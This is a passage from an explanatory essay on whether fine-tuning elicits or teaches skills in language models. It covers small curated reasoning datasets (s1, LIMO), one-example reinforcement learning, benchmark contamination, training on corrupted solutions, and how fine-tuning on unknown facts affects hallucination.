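It also makes the word "pretraining" ambiguous. Lambert, in Interconnects, counts this late stage as part of post-training. By his definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis would be false for a skill learned in that stage, even if the last thousand examples taught the model nothing.

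### Had the model seen the test?

The model might also have seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues checked by giving models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without being given the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

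In one case the prompt gave only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The Qwen model supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then correctly answered 7. A model can't work out that condition from the opening words, so the problem was almost certainly in its training data.

The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model, which is closer to the one used for LIMO and s1, completed 21.2% of the MATH500 problems and four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (13.3%). A model with 32 billion parameters could well have memorised more. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared a run of about eight words with the test questions, but that filtering can't remove anything the model saw in pretraining.

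Still, contamination alone explains the gains poorly. The untuned model had been through the same pretraining and got most of AIME 2024 wrong, so fine-tuning would have had to make it produce answers it had memorised but wasn't giving. That would also be elicitation, but it would bring out memorised answers rather than mathematical skill.

AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because the exam took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. In Wu and colleagues' test, neither 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could complete any of its problems when given the first 60% of the text. The original s1 scored 26.7% on the exam, about half its score on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek R1 also scored about ten points lower on the 2025 exam, so harder problems may explain part of the drop. But s1.1, a second version trained on new solutions to the same 1,000 questions, scored 50.0%, and the 817-example LIMO model scored 44.6%,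 so these models are doing more than recalling old answers.

### What the stronger model's solutions supplied

For s1.1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the same questions but replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek R1's, which nearly doubled the score on AIME 2025. The source of the solutions evidently matters a great deal, so the student model may be learning mathematics from a model that is better at it.

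The 1,000 examples in s1 come to 4.7 million tokens, over six times as much text as LIMA's 1,000. At the illustrative rate of one bit per token used earlier, that is nearly 600 kilobytes of information, about the size of a long novel's text. Premise 1, that a few examples carry little information, is therefore much less safe here than for ten algebra problems.

Other experiments suggest that the solutions help in large part by showing the model how to work through a problem. Ye and colleagues took 500 questions with several correct solutions each and sorted the solutions into five levels of quality. Models trained on better-presented solutions scored higher at each step up in quality, although all the solutions reached the right answer. The choice of problems also mattered. When R1 wrote all the solutions, training on 500 AIME problems instead of 500 easy ones raised the AIME 2024 score by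 16 points, to 51.5%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried cutting off every training example at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74% of them. The resulting model wrote about three times as much reasoning per problem as one trained on complete examples, but scored only 30.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0%. Longer reasoning was clearly not enough, and the model also needed examples showing how a long argument reaches its answer. Those answers didn't always have to be right, since a grading model judged only 53.6% of s1's training solutions correct.

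This evidence doesn't rule out that fine-tuning teaches some new skill. But the older Qwen model also trained on LIMO's excellent solutions and did not become good at AIME. The demonstrations and the starting model both matter, as Ye and colleagues' two conditions imply.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning can remove the need for a stronger teacher, since the model learns from its own attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single problem, giving it a reward of 1 when its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

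Training on the best single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost identical results: 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%.

Another of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, though the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model already reached 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, so it had very little to learn from the problem. Training on a single geometry problem also raised the model's score on the algebra questions in MATH500 from 37.1% to 89.5%, even though one geometry problem could not plausibly contain the algebra needed to answer them.

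This is about the clearest case of elicitation in these experiments, but what was elicited is less clear. On one MATH500 question, the untrained model repeated the problem and then wrote "Highlight" over and over without giving an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or the full set, to correcting this sort of failure. In a separate run, they removed the reward and kept only a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. The MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%, so the model made nearly three-quarters of the original gain without feedback on whether its answers were right.

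Wu and colleagues found a related problem with the starting scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH500 with questions in the standard chat format than with the bare questions. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to its score without the format. Any gain on MATH500 is also suspect because the model could complete over half of the test's problems from memory.

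The gains were smaller on the newer exam, AIME 2025. Training on the sail problem alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.7% to 10.8%, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6%. The gain from the single problem was about half that from the full set and amounts to little more than one extra correct answer in 30.

The starting model matters here as well. With the sail problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500. The full set took it to 43.2%, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the small gain. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between models on randomly generated arithmetic, which no model could have memorised. They trained on 700 long calculations, with higher rewards for answers closer to the correct value. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of its own 16 earlier attempts, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct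 did not. The Qwen model could already do single steps accurately, and Wu and colleagues think it learned to maintain that accuracy through longer calculations. This result shows that contamination doesn't fully explain Qwen's advantage over Llama. It is also hard to classify as either elicitation or teaching, because the model already had the parts of the skill but couldn't reliably combine them.

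"One example" also understates the amount of training. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times per step. When trained on the sail problem, it reached its best MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. By then its reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with a correct solution, though its reasoning on test questions was still readable.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, so the content of the example seems to matter even when training uses only one.

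### Where more examples still help

The success of s1 depended on having 59,000 solutions from which to choose the right 1,000. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 at random, the model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. When they selected only for a spread of subjects, it scored 26.7%, the same as the untuned model.

Training on all 59,000 worked solutions gave 53.3% accuracy, against 50.0% for the selected thousand, and used 394 processor-hours instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the extra gain as insubstantial. But the test had only 30 problems, and their 95% confidence interval runs from the full set being 13 points worse to it being 20 points better, so the full set could still be considerably better.

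Ye and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond 800 examples. This is clearest on MATH500, where the score rose from 94.8% with 400 examples to 95.8% with 2,000, but there was hardly any room left to improve. On the harder AIME 2024, the score rose from 57.5% with 400 examples to 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. They added the best examples first, so the larger sets contained weaker solutions on average. That would tend to reduce the gains from adding examples even if more examples of equal quality kept helping.

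Comparisons with much larger datasets are hard to interpret because the datasets differ in the kind of solutions they contain as well as in size. Ye and colleagues found that training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems, lowered the model's average across their tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. Training on another set of 114,000 raised it to 58.3%, while training on LIMO's 800 raised it to 78.1%. These results are good evidence for choosing examples carefully, but they don't show what 100,000 examples as good as LIMO's would do.

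A more informative comparison is with DeepSeek's own fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was trained on 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues give its AIME 2024 score as 72.6% in one comparison and 58.3% in another, so its advantage over s1.1, which scored 56.7%, is either 15.9 or 1.6 percentage points. On AIME 2025 the two models score almost the same, at 49.6% and 50.0%.

More problems helped more clearly when Wang and colleagues started from a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long solutions. Reinforcement learning on one problem raised the model's score on AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME, from 60.9% to 71.6%, and training on the full set of 1,209 raised it to 80.6%. The model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so it may already have made the easy gains that come from changing how it answers.

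## Training on wrong answers and corrupted reasoning

Nearly half of s1's training solutions had wrong answers, yet the model still improved. Other researchers deliberately put errors into training solutions and found that a model can imitate a lot of false mathematics and still get better at mathematics. This seems to favour elicitation.

If a developer trains one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, and both improve by about the same amount, one can argue that the second copy must already have had the correct methods, because the solutions it trained on didn't contain them. The first copy started from the same weights, so it had them too, and the correct solutions added little. This would also rescue premise 1 for long solutions like those in s1, because the model apparently didn't need most of the information in them.

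The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2022, Min and colleagues gave language models prompts whose examples had random labels, and found that the models classified new texts almost as well as they did with correct labels. The examples seemed to convey what kind of task it was and what an answer looked like, but not how to find the answer. Fine-tuning is a harder case, because it changes the weights and a model can learn the errors. (If the labels are purely random, there is nothing general to learn from them, and Donoway and colleagues' measure in bits accordingly predicts a value of zero.)

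### Corrupted digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the most thorough set of corruptions. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model used in LIMO and s1, on about 17,000 of DeepSeek R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Training an adapter worked about as well as training all the weights.

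Li and colleagues used a smaller set of 4,618 mathematics solutions for the corruption experiments, all written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Each solution contains long reasoning, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy write-up. The scores below are averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. Where the researchers varied the amount of corruption, the share they changed is in brackets.

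| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5% (20%), 64.2% (50%), 62.0% (70%), 2.7% (100%) |
| Sentences with reasoning keywords removed | 62.3% (20%), 65.9% (50%), 63.0% (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% (33%), 57.2% (67%), 56.1% (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% (33%), 53.5% (67%), 49.5% (100%) |
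| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 63.7% (33%), 52.0% (67%), 44.5% (100%) |

(Li and colleagues print 56.7% as the untuned model's average, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The keywords are words and phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a change of approach. Removing a fifth of the sentences that contained them lowered scores more than removing all of them, which only makes sense as noise. Differences of three or four points in the table therefore mean little. Most of the 3.2-point drop from training on wrong answers comes from three AIME problems.

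An invented solution shows two of the changes. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 4 or 6. In the middle column, random digits replace 21 of the original 30 digits, and two of the random digits happen to match the ones they replaced.

| Original | 70% of digits replaced | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| There are 60 ÷ 4 = 15 multiples of 4 and 60 ÷ 6 = 10 multiples of 6. | There are 83 ÷ 4 = 17 multiples of 9 and 20 ÷ 5 = 46 multiples of 6. | Wait, that counts some numbers twice. They are the multiples of 12, and there are 60 ÷ 12 = 5. |
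| Together that makes 15 + 10 = 25. | Together that makes 72 + 18 = 95. | So the answer is 25 − 5 = 20. |
| Wait, that counts some numbers twice. They are the multiples of 12, and there are 60 ÷ 12 = 5. | Wait, that counts some numbers twice. They are the multiples of 47, and there are 61 ÷ 30 = 5. | There are 60 ÷ 4 = 15 multiples of 4 and 60 ÷ 6 = 10 multiples of 6. |
| So the answer is 25 − 5 = 20. | So the answer is 28 − 5 = 70. | Together that makes 15 + 10 = 25. |

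Almost every calculation in the middle column is wrong, but the plan is intact, which is to count both kinds of number, add the counts and subtract the overlap. The shuffled column's calculations are all correct, but the argument makes no sense because the steps are out of order.

Replacing 70% of the digits is also less destructive than it sounds. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so the original digit still appears in

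$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 37\%$$

of places, while each of the nine wrong digits appears in only 7%. A model that learned these frequencies and then wrote the most probable digit would still write the right one. In bits, a clean digit carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ if all ten are equally likely, and a digit corrupted in this way carries about 0.37 bits about the original. That is a ninth as much, but it isn't nothing, and thousands of long solutions contain a great many digits.

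When Li and colleagues replaced every digit, so that the right one was no more likely than any other, the average fell to 2.7%. The model had learned to write random digits, which would ruin any calculation, though it probably hadn't forgotten how to add. So a model does learn the content of its demonstrations, even when it is false, and the small loss at 70% can't mean that the model ignored the numbers altogether.

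To test the effect of structure, Li and colleagues used another model to divide the reasoning into steps wherever it backtracked, checked a result or otherwise broke off. They changed only these steps and left the final write-up unchanged. Shuffling all the steps removed most of the improvement, even though the model trained on them wrote about 18,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,000 for the model trained on ordered steps. Over 92% of the shuffled-step model's responses started with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other solutions would introduce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

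The deletion result is the most useful for deciding between elicitation and teaching. With every reasoning step deleted, the model trained only on the write-ups, and its average score fell below the untuned model's even though the write-ups were correct and explained each step of the solution. Li and colleagues also found a drop after training on short solutions from NuminaMath, which lowered the MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. If the long solutions had helped mainly by supplying mathematical facts and methods, the short ones should have helped at least a little.

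The paper's subtitle, which says that "structure, not content" is what matters, overstates the results. Steps taken from other solutions are about other problems, so inserting them changes the content as well as the structure. Shuffling the steps is a cleaner test, but the content of a mathematical argument surely includes which claim follows from which. The results do support the narrower claim that a model can learn to reason at length from solutions with many wrong numbers, as long as the solutions are coherent.

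### Wrong answers that beat human solutions

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on solutions written by people with fine-tuning on solutions written by a model. The researchers had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each MATH training problem 64 times, then sorted its attempts by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on the right-answer attempts, the wrong-answer attempts, or correct solutions that people had written for MATH problems. They also had the larger model write deliberately absurd solutions and mixed these with its right-answer attempts in different proportions.

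The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, a base model with about 2 billion parameters. Starting loss is the model's loss on the solutions before fine-tuning, and accuracy is the highest the model reached during training.

| Training solutions | Starting loss | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% |
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
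| 25% deliberately flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

Training on wrong-answer solutions gave an average score of 18.3%, compared with 16.2% for correct human ones, a small difference that held up over five training runs. The difference was much larger on GSM8K, the grade-school problems. With 594 examples of each kind, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions and 40% after training on wrong-answer ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% and 59%, respectively.

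Beating human solutions is easier than it sounds, though. After training on the human solutions, Gemma scored 17% on MATH500 and Llama scored 39% on GSM8K. Both models got the same scores with no training when the prompt included four worked examples. The human solutions were evidently poor training data for these models, and why they helped so little needs explaining as much as why the wrong answers helped.

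Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. This fits the losses at the start of training, which were much higher for Gemma on the human solutions than on anything the larger model wrote. To test the explanation directly, they had the larger model rewrite the human solutions in its own words, keeping the reasoning and the answers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which did better after training on the rewritten human solutions than on any other set.

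The rewriting made surprisingly little difference to how predictable the solutions were. Perplexity, which measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 0.05 bits per token. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the rewritten solution ends by stating its answer in the exact form that the test prompt requests, and the human original doesn't. If that example is typical, learning how to present an answer also contributed to the improvement in test results.

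Their other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer may be mostly right. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are required. The larger model split this into the correct three cases but miscounted two of them and got 15 instead of 9. Chandra and colleagues read ten of its wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found seriously flawed reasoning in four. In one of these, the model counted the same case three times and reached 9 by luck.

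The deliberately flawed solutions test this explanation because they contain hardly any valid steps. One calculates the number of lemons needed for lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of these solutions in the training set increased, and a model trained only on them was less accurate than the untuned model. The starting loss hardly changed, so resemblance to the model's own text can't be enough by itself.

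Correctness also mattered a great deal in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The three small models that Chandra and colleagues tested scored between 34% and 38% after training on solutions with right answers, and between 16% and 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers.

These findings seriously weaken the argument from corrupted content, which depends on the assumption that a model trained on incorrect solutions has no correct methods to learn from. A solution with a wrong answer may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, and a model can learn from the correct steps. When the researchers removed nearly all of the correct steps, the improvement disappeared.

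### A model with nothing to elicit

If tolerance of false reasoning is a sign of latent skill, a model without any latent skill shouldn't tolerate it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested such a model in *Beyond Semantics*. They started with random weights and no pretraining, and trained a model of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes to find paths through 30 by 30 grids.

Each training example contained a maze, a log of the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, takes to find the shortest path, and the path itself. Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version of the training set in which each maze kept its correct path but had the log from a different maze. Models solved 10.0% of new mazes when trained on paths alone, 79.9% when trained with the correct logs, and 83.3% when trained with the swapped logs. When the researchers trained on mazes from a different generator,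 models solved 89.1% with the swapped logs and 56.2% with the correct ones.

Irrelevant reasoning therefore helped a model that had no existing maze skill to bring out. The paths were still correct, and the model must have learned everything it knew about mazes from the examples. The training taught a new skill, and corrupted reasoning harmed it no more than it harmed Li and colleagues' fine-tuning.

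Nobody knows exactly why the swapped logs helped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped logs did worse than models trained on only one kind. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that the words a model writes before its answer carry the state of a computation from one token to the next, whatever they mean in English. If so, reasoning that looks false or irrelevant to a reader might still be useful to the model, and researchers can't tell what a demonstration gives the model just by reading it.

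The result didn't really carry over to a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes with an adapter. They considered the outcome largely consistent with the earlier result, because the model trained on swapped logs solved 98.0% of the mazes and the untuned model solved 1.3%. But a model trained on paths alone, without logs, solved 99.7%. Across five kinds of maze, training on swapped logs beat training without logs on only one, where the models solved 0.7% and 0.2%. On mazes with long corridors, the model trained on correct logs solved 99.3%, compared with 76.6% for the one trained on swapped logs.

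Half a million examples is also not a small sample, whereas Li and colleagues got their improvement from 4,618. It seems reasonable to reply that tolerance of errors is evidence of elicitation only when the training set is small, but the argument would then rest mostly on the small number of examples, and the corruption would add less to it than it first appeared to.

### Habits of reasoning

Correct and incorrect solutions can have more in common than their format. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter base models on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started low, but Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Even before training, Qwen more often checked its results, dropped approaches that weren't working, set itself intermediate goals and worked backwards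 from the target. Llama did little of this before or during training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on 1,000 Countdown solutions, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed these habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The Llama model now did as well as the Qwen model or better, even when all the solutions had wrong answers. Solutions with no reasoning, or with the reasoning replaced by placeholder tokens of the same length, left it at around 30–35%. Writing more tokens was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, at least in this model.

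Gandhi and colleagues measured all of this after reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and could have corrected whatever the model had learned from the wrong solutions. This may be why wrong answers did no harm in their study but halved some of the Countdown scores in *Shape of Thought*, where fine-tuning was the only training.

The 1,000 solutions may well have taught the Llama model to backtrack, rather than merely selecting the habit as fine-tuning does with format. Before fine-tuning, the model hardly ever backtracked, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 seldom did. The experiment can't settle the question, though, because a better prompt might have drawn the habit out. The solutions all failed to reach their targets, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from them except through the individual steps.

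In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued the Llama model's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that they had selected and rewritten to display the habits. After reinforcement learning, this Llama model matched the Qwen model, while a version trained on similar text without the habits improved little. How a model responds to later training can therefore depend on habits it picked up in pretraining, regardless of how much mathematics it knows.

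The starting model also matters when the training signal contains no mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) gave models random rewards during reinforcement learning. Some families of models still got better at mathematics, while others didn't. This supports the argument from corrupted content more cleanly than training on wrong solutions does, because random rewards can't teach mathematics. As in Wang and colleagues' run with no reward, the improvement must have come from the models' own attempts, though contamination makes it harder to say whether the Qwen models drew on skill or memory.

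### How far the argument gets

The evidence is strongest for the effect of format. Training on correct but short solutions made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct worse, and training on long solutions full of wrong numbers made it better, so it mainly gained a way of working through problems at length from Li and colleagues' demonstrations. This includes habits such as checking and backtracking, which a model can pick up from solutions that reach the wrong answer. The model may not have had these habits before, in which case the fine-tuning taught it the habits and brought out mathematical skill it already had.

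Tolerance of errors in the training data is weak evidence alone that a model already had mathematical skill. Wrong solutions contain correct steps, noisy digits still carry information about the right ones, and a model trained from scratch can also learn from irrelevant reasoning. Sampling from the untuned model is a more direct test. Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts at each OlympiadBench problem from several untuned models and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Their fine-tuned models did about as well with one attempt as the untuned models did with 2 to 16. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely improved it.

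Some of those extra successes were probably lucky guesses, and the untuned and fine-tuned models may not have solved the same problems. Still, the models that gained most from fine-tuning were the ones that could already find the answers in a few tries, as we would expect if fine-tuning elicits a skill the model already has.

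## Teaching a model facts it does not know

New, arbitrary facts are the clearest case of teaching. Nobody can be sure which parts of a mathematical skill the starting model lacked, but it is much easier to tell whether it lacked a fact. A model can't work out where a particular stranger was born from other things it knows, so if it couldn't name the birthplace before fine-tuning and can afterwards, the training almost certainly supplied the answer. Raghavendra and colleagues used news events to show that fine-tuning can add facts, but they did not show how much training this takes or what happens to the facts a model already has.

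### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short factual questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the Wikidata database. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer made by always taking the most probable token and 16 sampled with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to grade how well the model knew each fact.

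| Grade | Condition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer is right with some of the prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
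| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A model could still have stored an "unknown" fact but give the correct answer too low a probability to appear in 170 tries. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the model on other facts. It then answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, so the fine-tuning brought out very few of those facts.

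In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) found slightly more improvement on unknown facts left out of training. They fine-tuned two models only on facts graded maybe known, then graded all the facts again. With Qwen2-7B, 3.4% of the unknown facts had moved up to maybe known or highly known, and with Llama 3 8B, 8.3% had. Some of this is sampling noise, and a model can sometimes guess one fact from another, but the models probably already stored a few of the unknown facts before fine-tuning.

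### Fitting new facts and losing old ones

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of about 6,000 questions, all the same size but with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model for up to 50 epochs (passes through the set), by which time it answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. The researchers treat a drop in its test score during training as a measure of hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements.

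The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its score on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at this point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to the test score. After 50 epochs, the unknown facts had clearly lowered the test score, and the drop was larger when they made up more of the training set.

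Gekhman and colleagues counted how many facts of each kind the model had fitted after each epoch, and found that test accuracy roughly followed a straight line ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other two numbers count the known and unknown facts fitted so far. If half of the set is unknown, fitting that half should cost about 4 points. The model trained on such a set did in fact fall from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

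The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

The damage seems to come from learning the unknown facts rather than from the long training needed to learn them. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, 50 epochs did very little harm. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, so the original result does not seem peculiar to PaLM. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested them on held-out highly known facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown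 facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall and finished at about 96%.

### Why half-known facts helped most

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning works best on the facts a model knows most securely. They graded facts by how well the model knew them and trained on one grade at a time.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
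|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on maybe-known facts worked best. Most of its advantage over training on highly known facts came from test questions about maybe-known facts, where accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1%.

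Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs to train on maybe-known facts to handle other such facts well, but they don't establish why. A likely reason is that the loss on a highly known fact is already low, so training on it changes little. An unknown fact has a high loss, but the model can reduce it only by storing something new. With a maybe-known fact, the model can reduce the loss by more reliably retrieving what it already has, and that improvement seems to carry over to other maybe-known facts.

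If so, this is elicitation, because the test facts weren't in the training set. It is also more than a change of format, because some training sets worked better than others even though all four used the same short questions and answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore accept only part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They agree that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, but think fine-tuning changes how well a model uses that knowledge, as well as its style.

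The results for unknown facts also show that elicitation happens faster than teaching. At the early stopping point, a model trained only on facts it didn't know could still answer 95.6% of the highly known questions. It had picked up the task from the unknown examples before it had learned many of their answers. Further training on the same examples lowered that score to 55.8%.

### What a model says when it is unsure

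Unknown facts in the training set also affect how a model answers questions that it has never known the answer to. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns a "blind guess" from them. If it can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. The best blind guess is

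$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In other words, it is the one set of answer probabilities, used for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but only over B and C for unfamiliar ones. On questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, the model tended to answer familiar ones correctly. The less familiar a question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C equal probability and ruling out A and D.

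They also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions after changing the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar, while still answering most familiar questions correctly. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on how familiar the question was. The base model evidently already had some internal signal of unfamiliarity, and fine-tuning taught it what to say in response.

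Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The model answered just over half of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, both at the early stopping point and after 50 epochs. The relabelling is a useful remedy, but we can't use it to identify what caused the original damage, because it removes both the new facts and the encouragement to guess.

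### Guessing, overwriting and losing access

A model trained on new facts might start getting an old fact wrong because it has learned to guess instead of using what it has stored. The new facts might instead have overwritten the old one. Or the old fact might still be stored but latent, meaning that training has cut off the model's access to it.

Kang and colleagues' blind guess explains errors about things a model never knew, but it explains less well why a model loses facts it did know. Kaplan and colleagues tested guessing against interference, where learning a new fact disturbs similar ones. They taught a model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

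The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had name-like or random labels. With a million places with name-like labels, its accuracy on held-out real facts fell 39 points from its peak, but with random labels it never fell more than 4 points. If the model had simply learned to guess, or had run out of capacity to store facts, the kind of label should not have mattered so much.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried names that were partly random, using 10,000 facts of each kind. The more closely the model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities, the more it forgot, with losses of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a key (its representation of a place) to an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by

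$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the $k$s are the keys of the two places, $u_y$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ are the output directions for answer $y$ and the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about a random label hardly affects the answer for Milan.

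This doesn't completely rule out guessing. A random label looks nothing like a city name, so a model could learn to guess only when it sees such a label. The habit would spread more easily to real cities if the invented places had more realistic names. Still, interference is the simpler explanation.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so the researchers knew exactly which facts each model had seen. A model first learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common. It then made no visible progress for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen.

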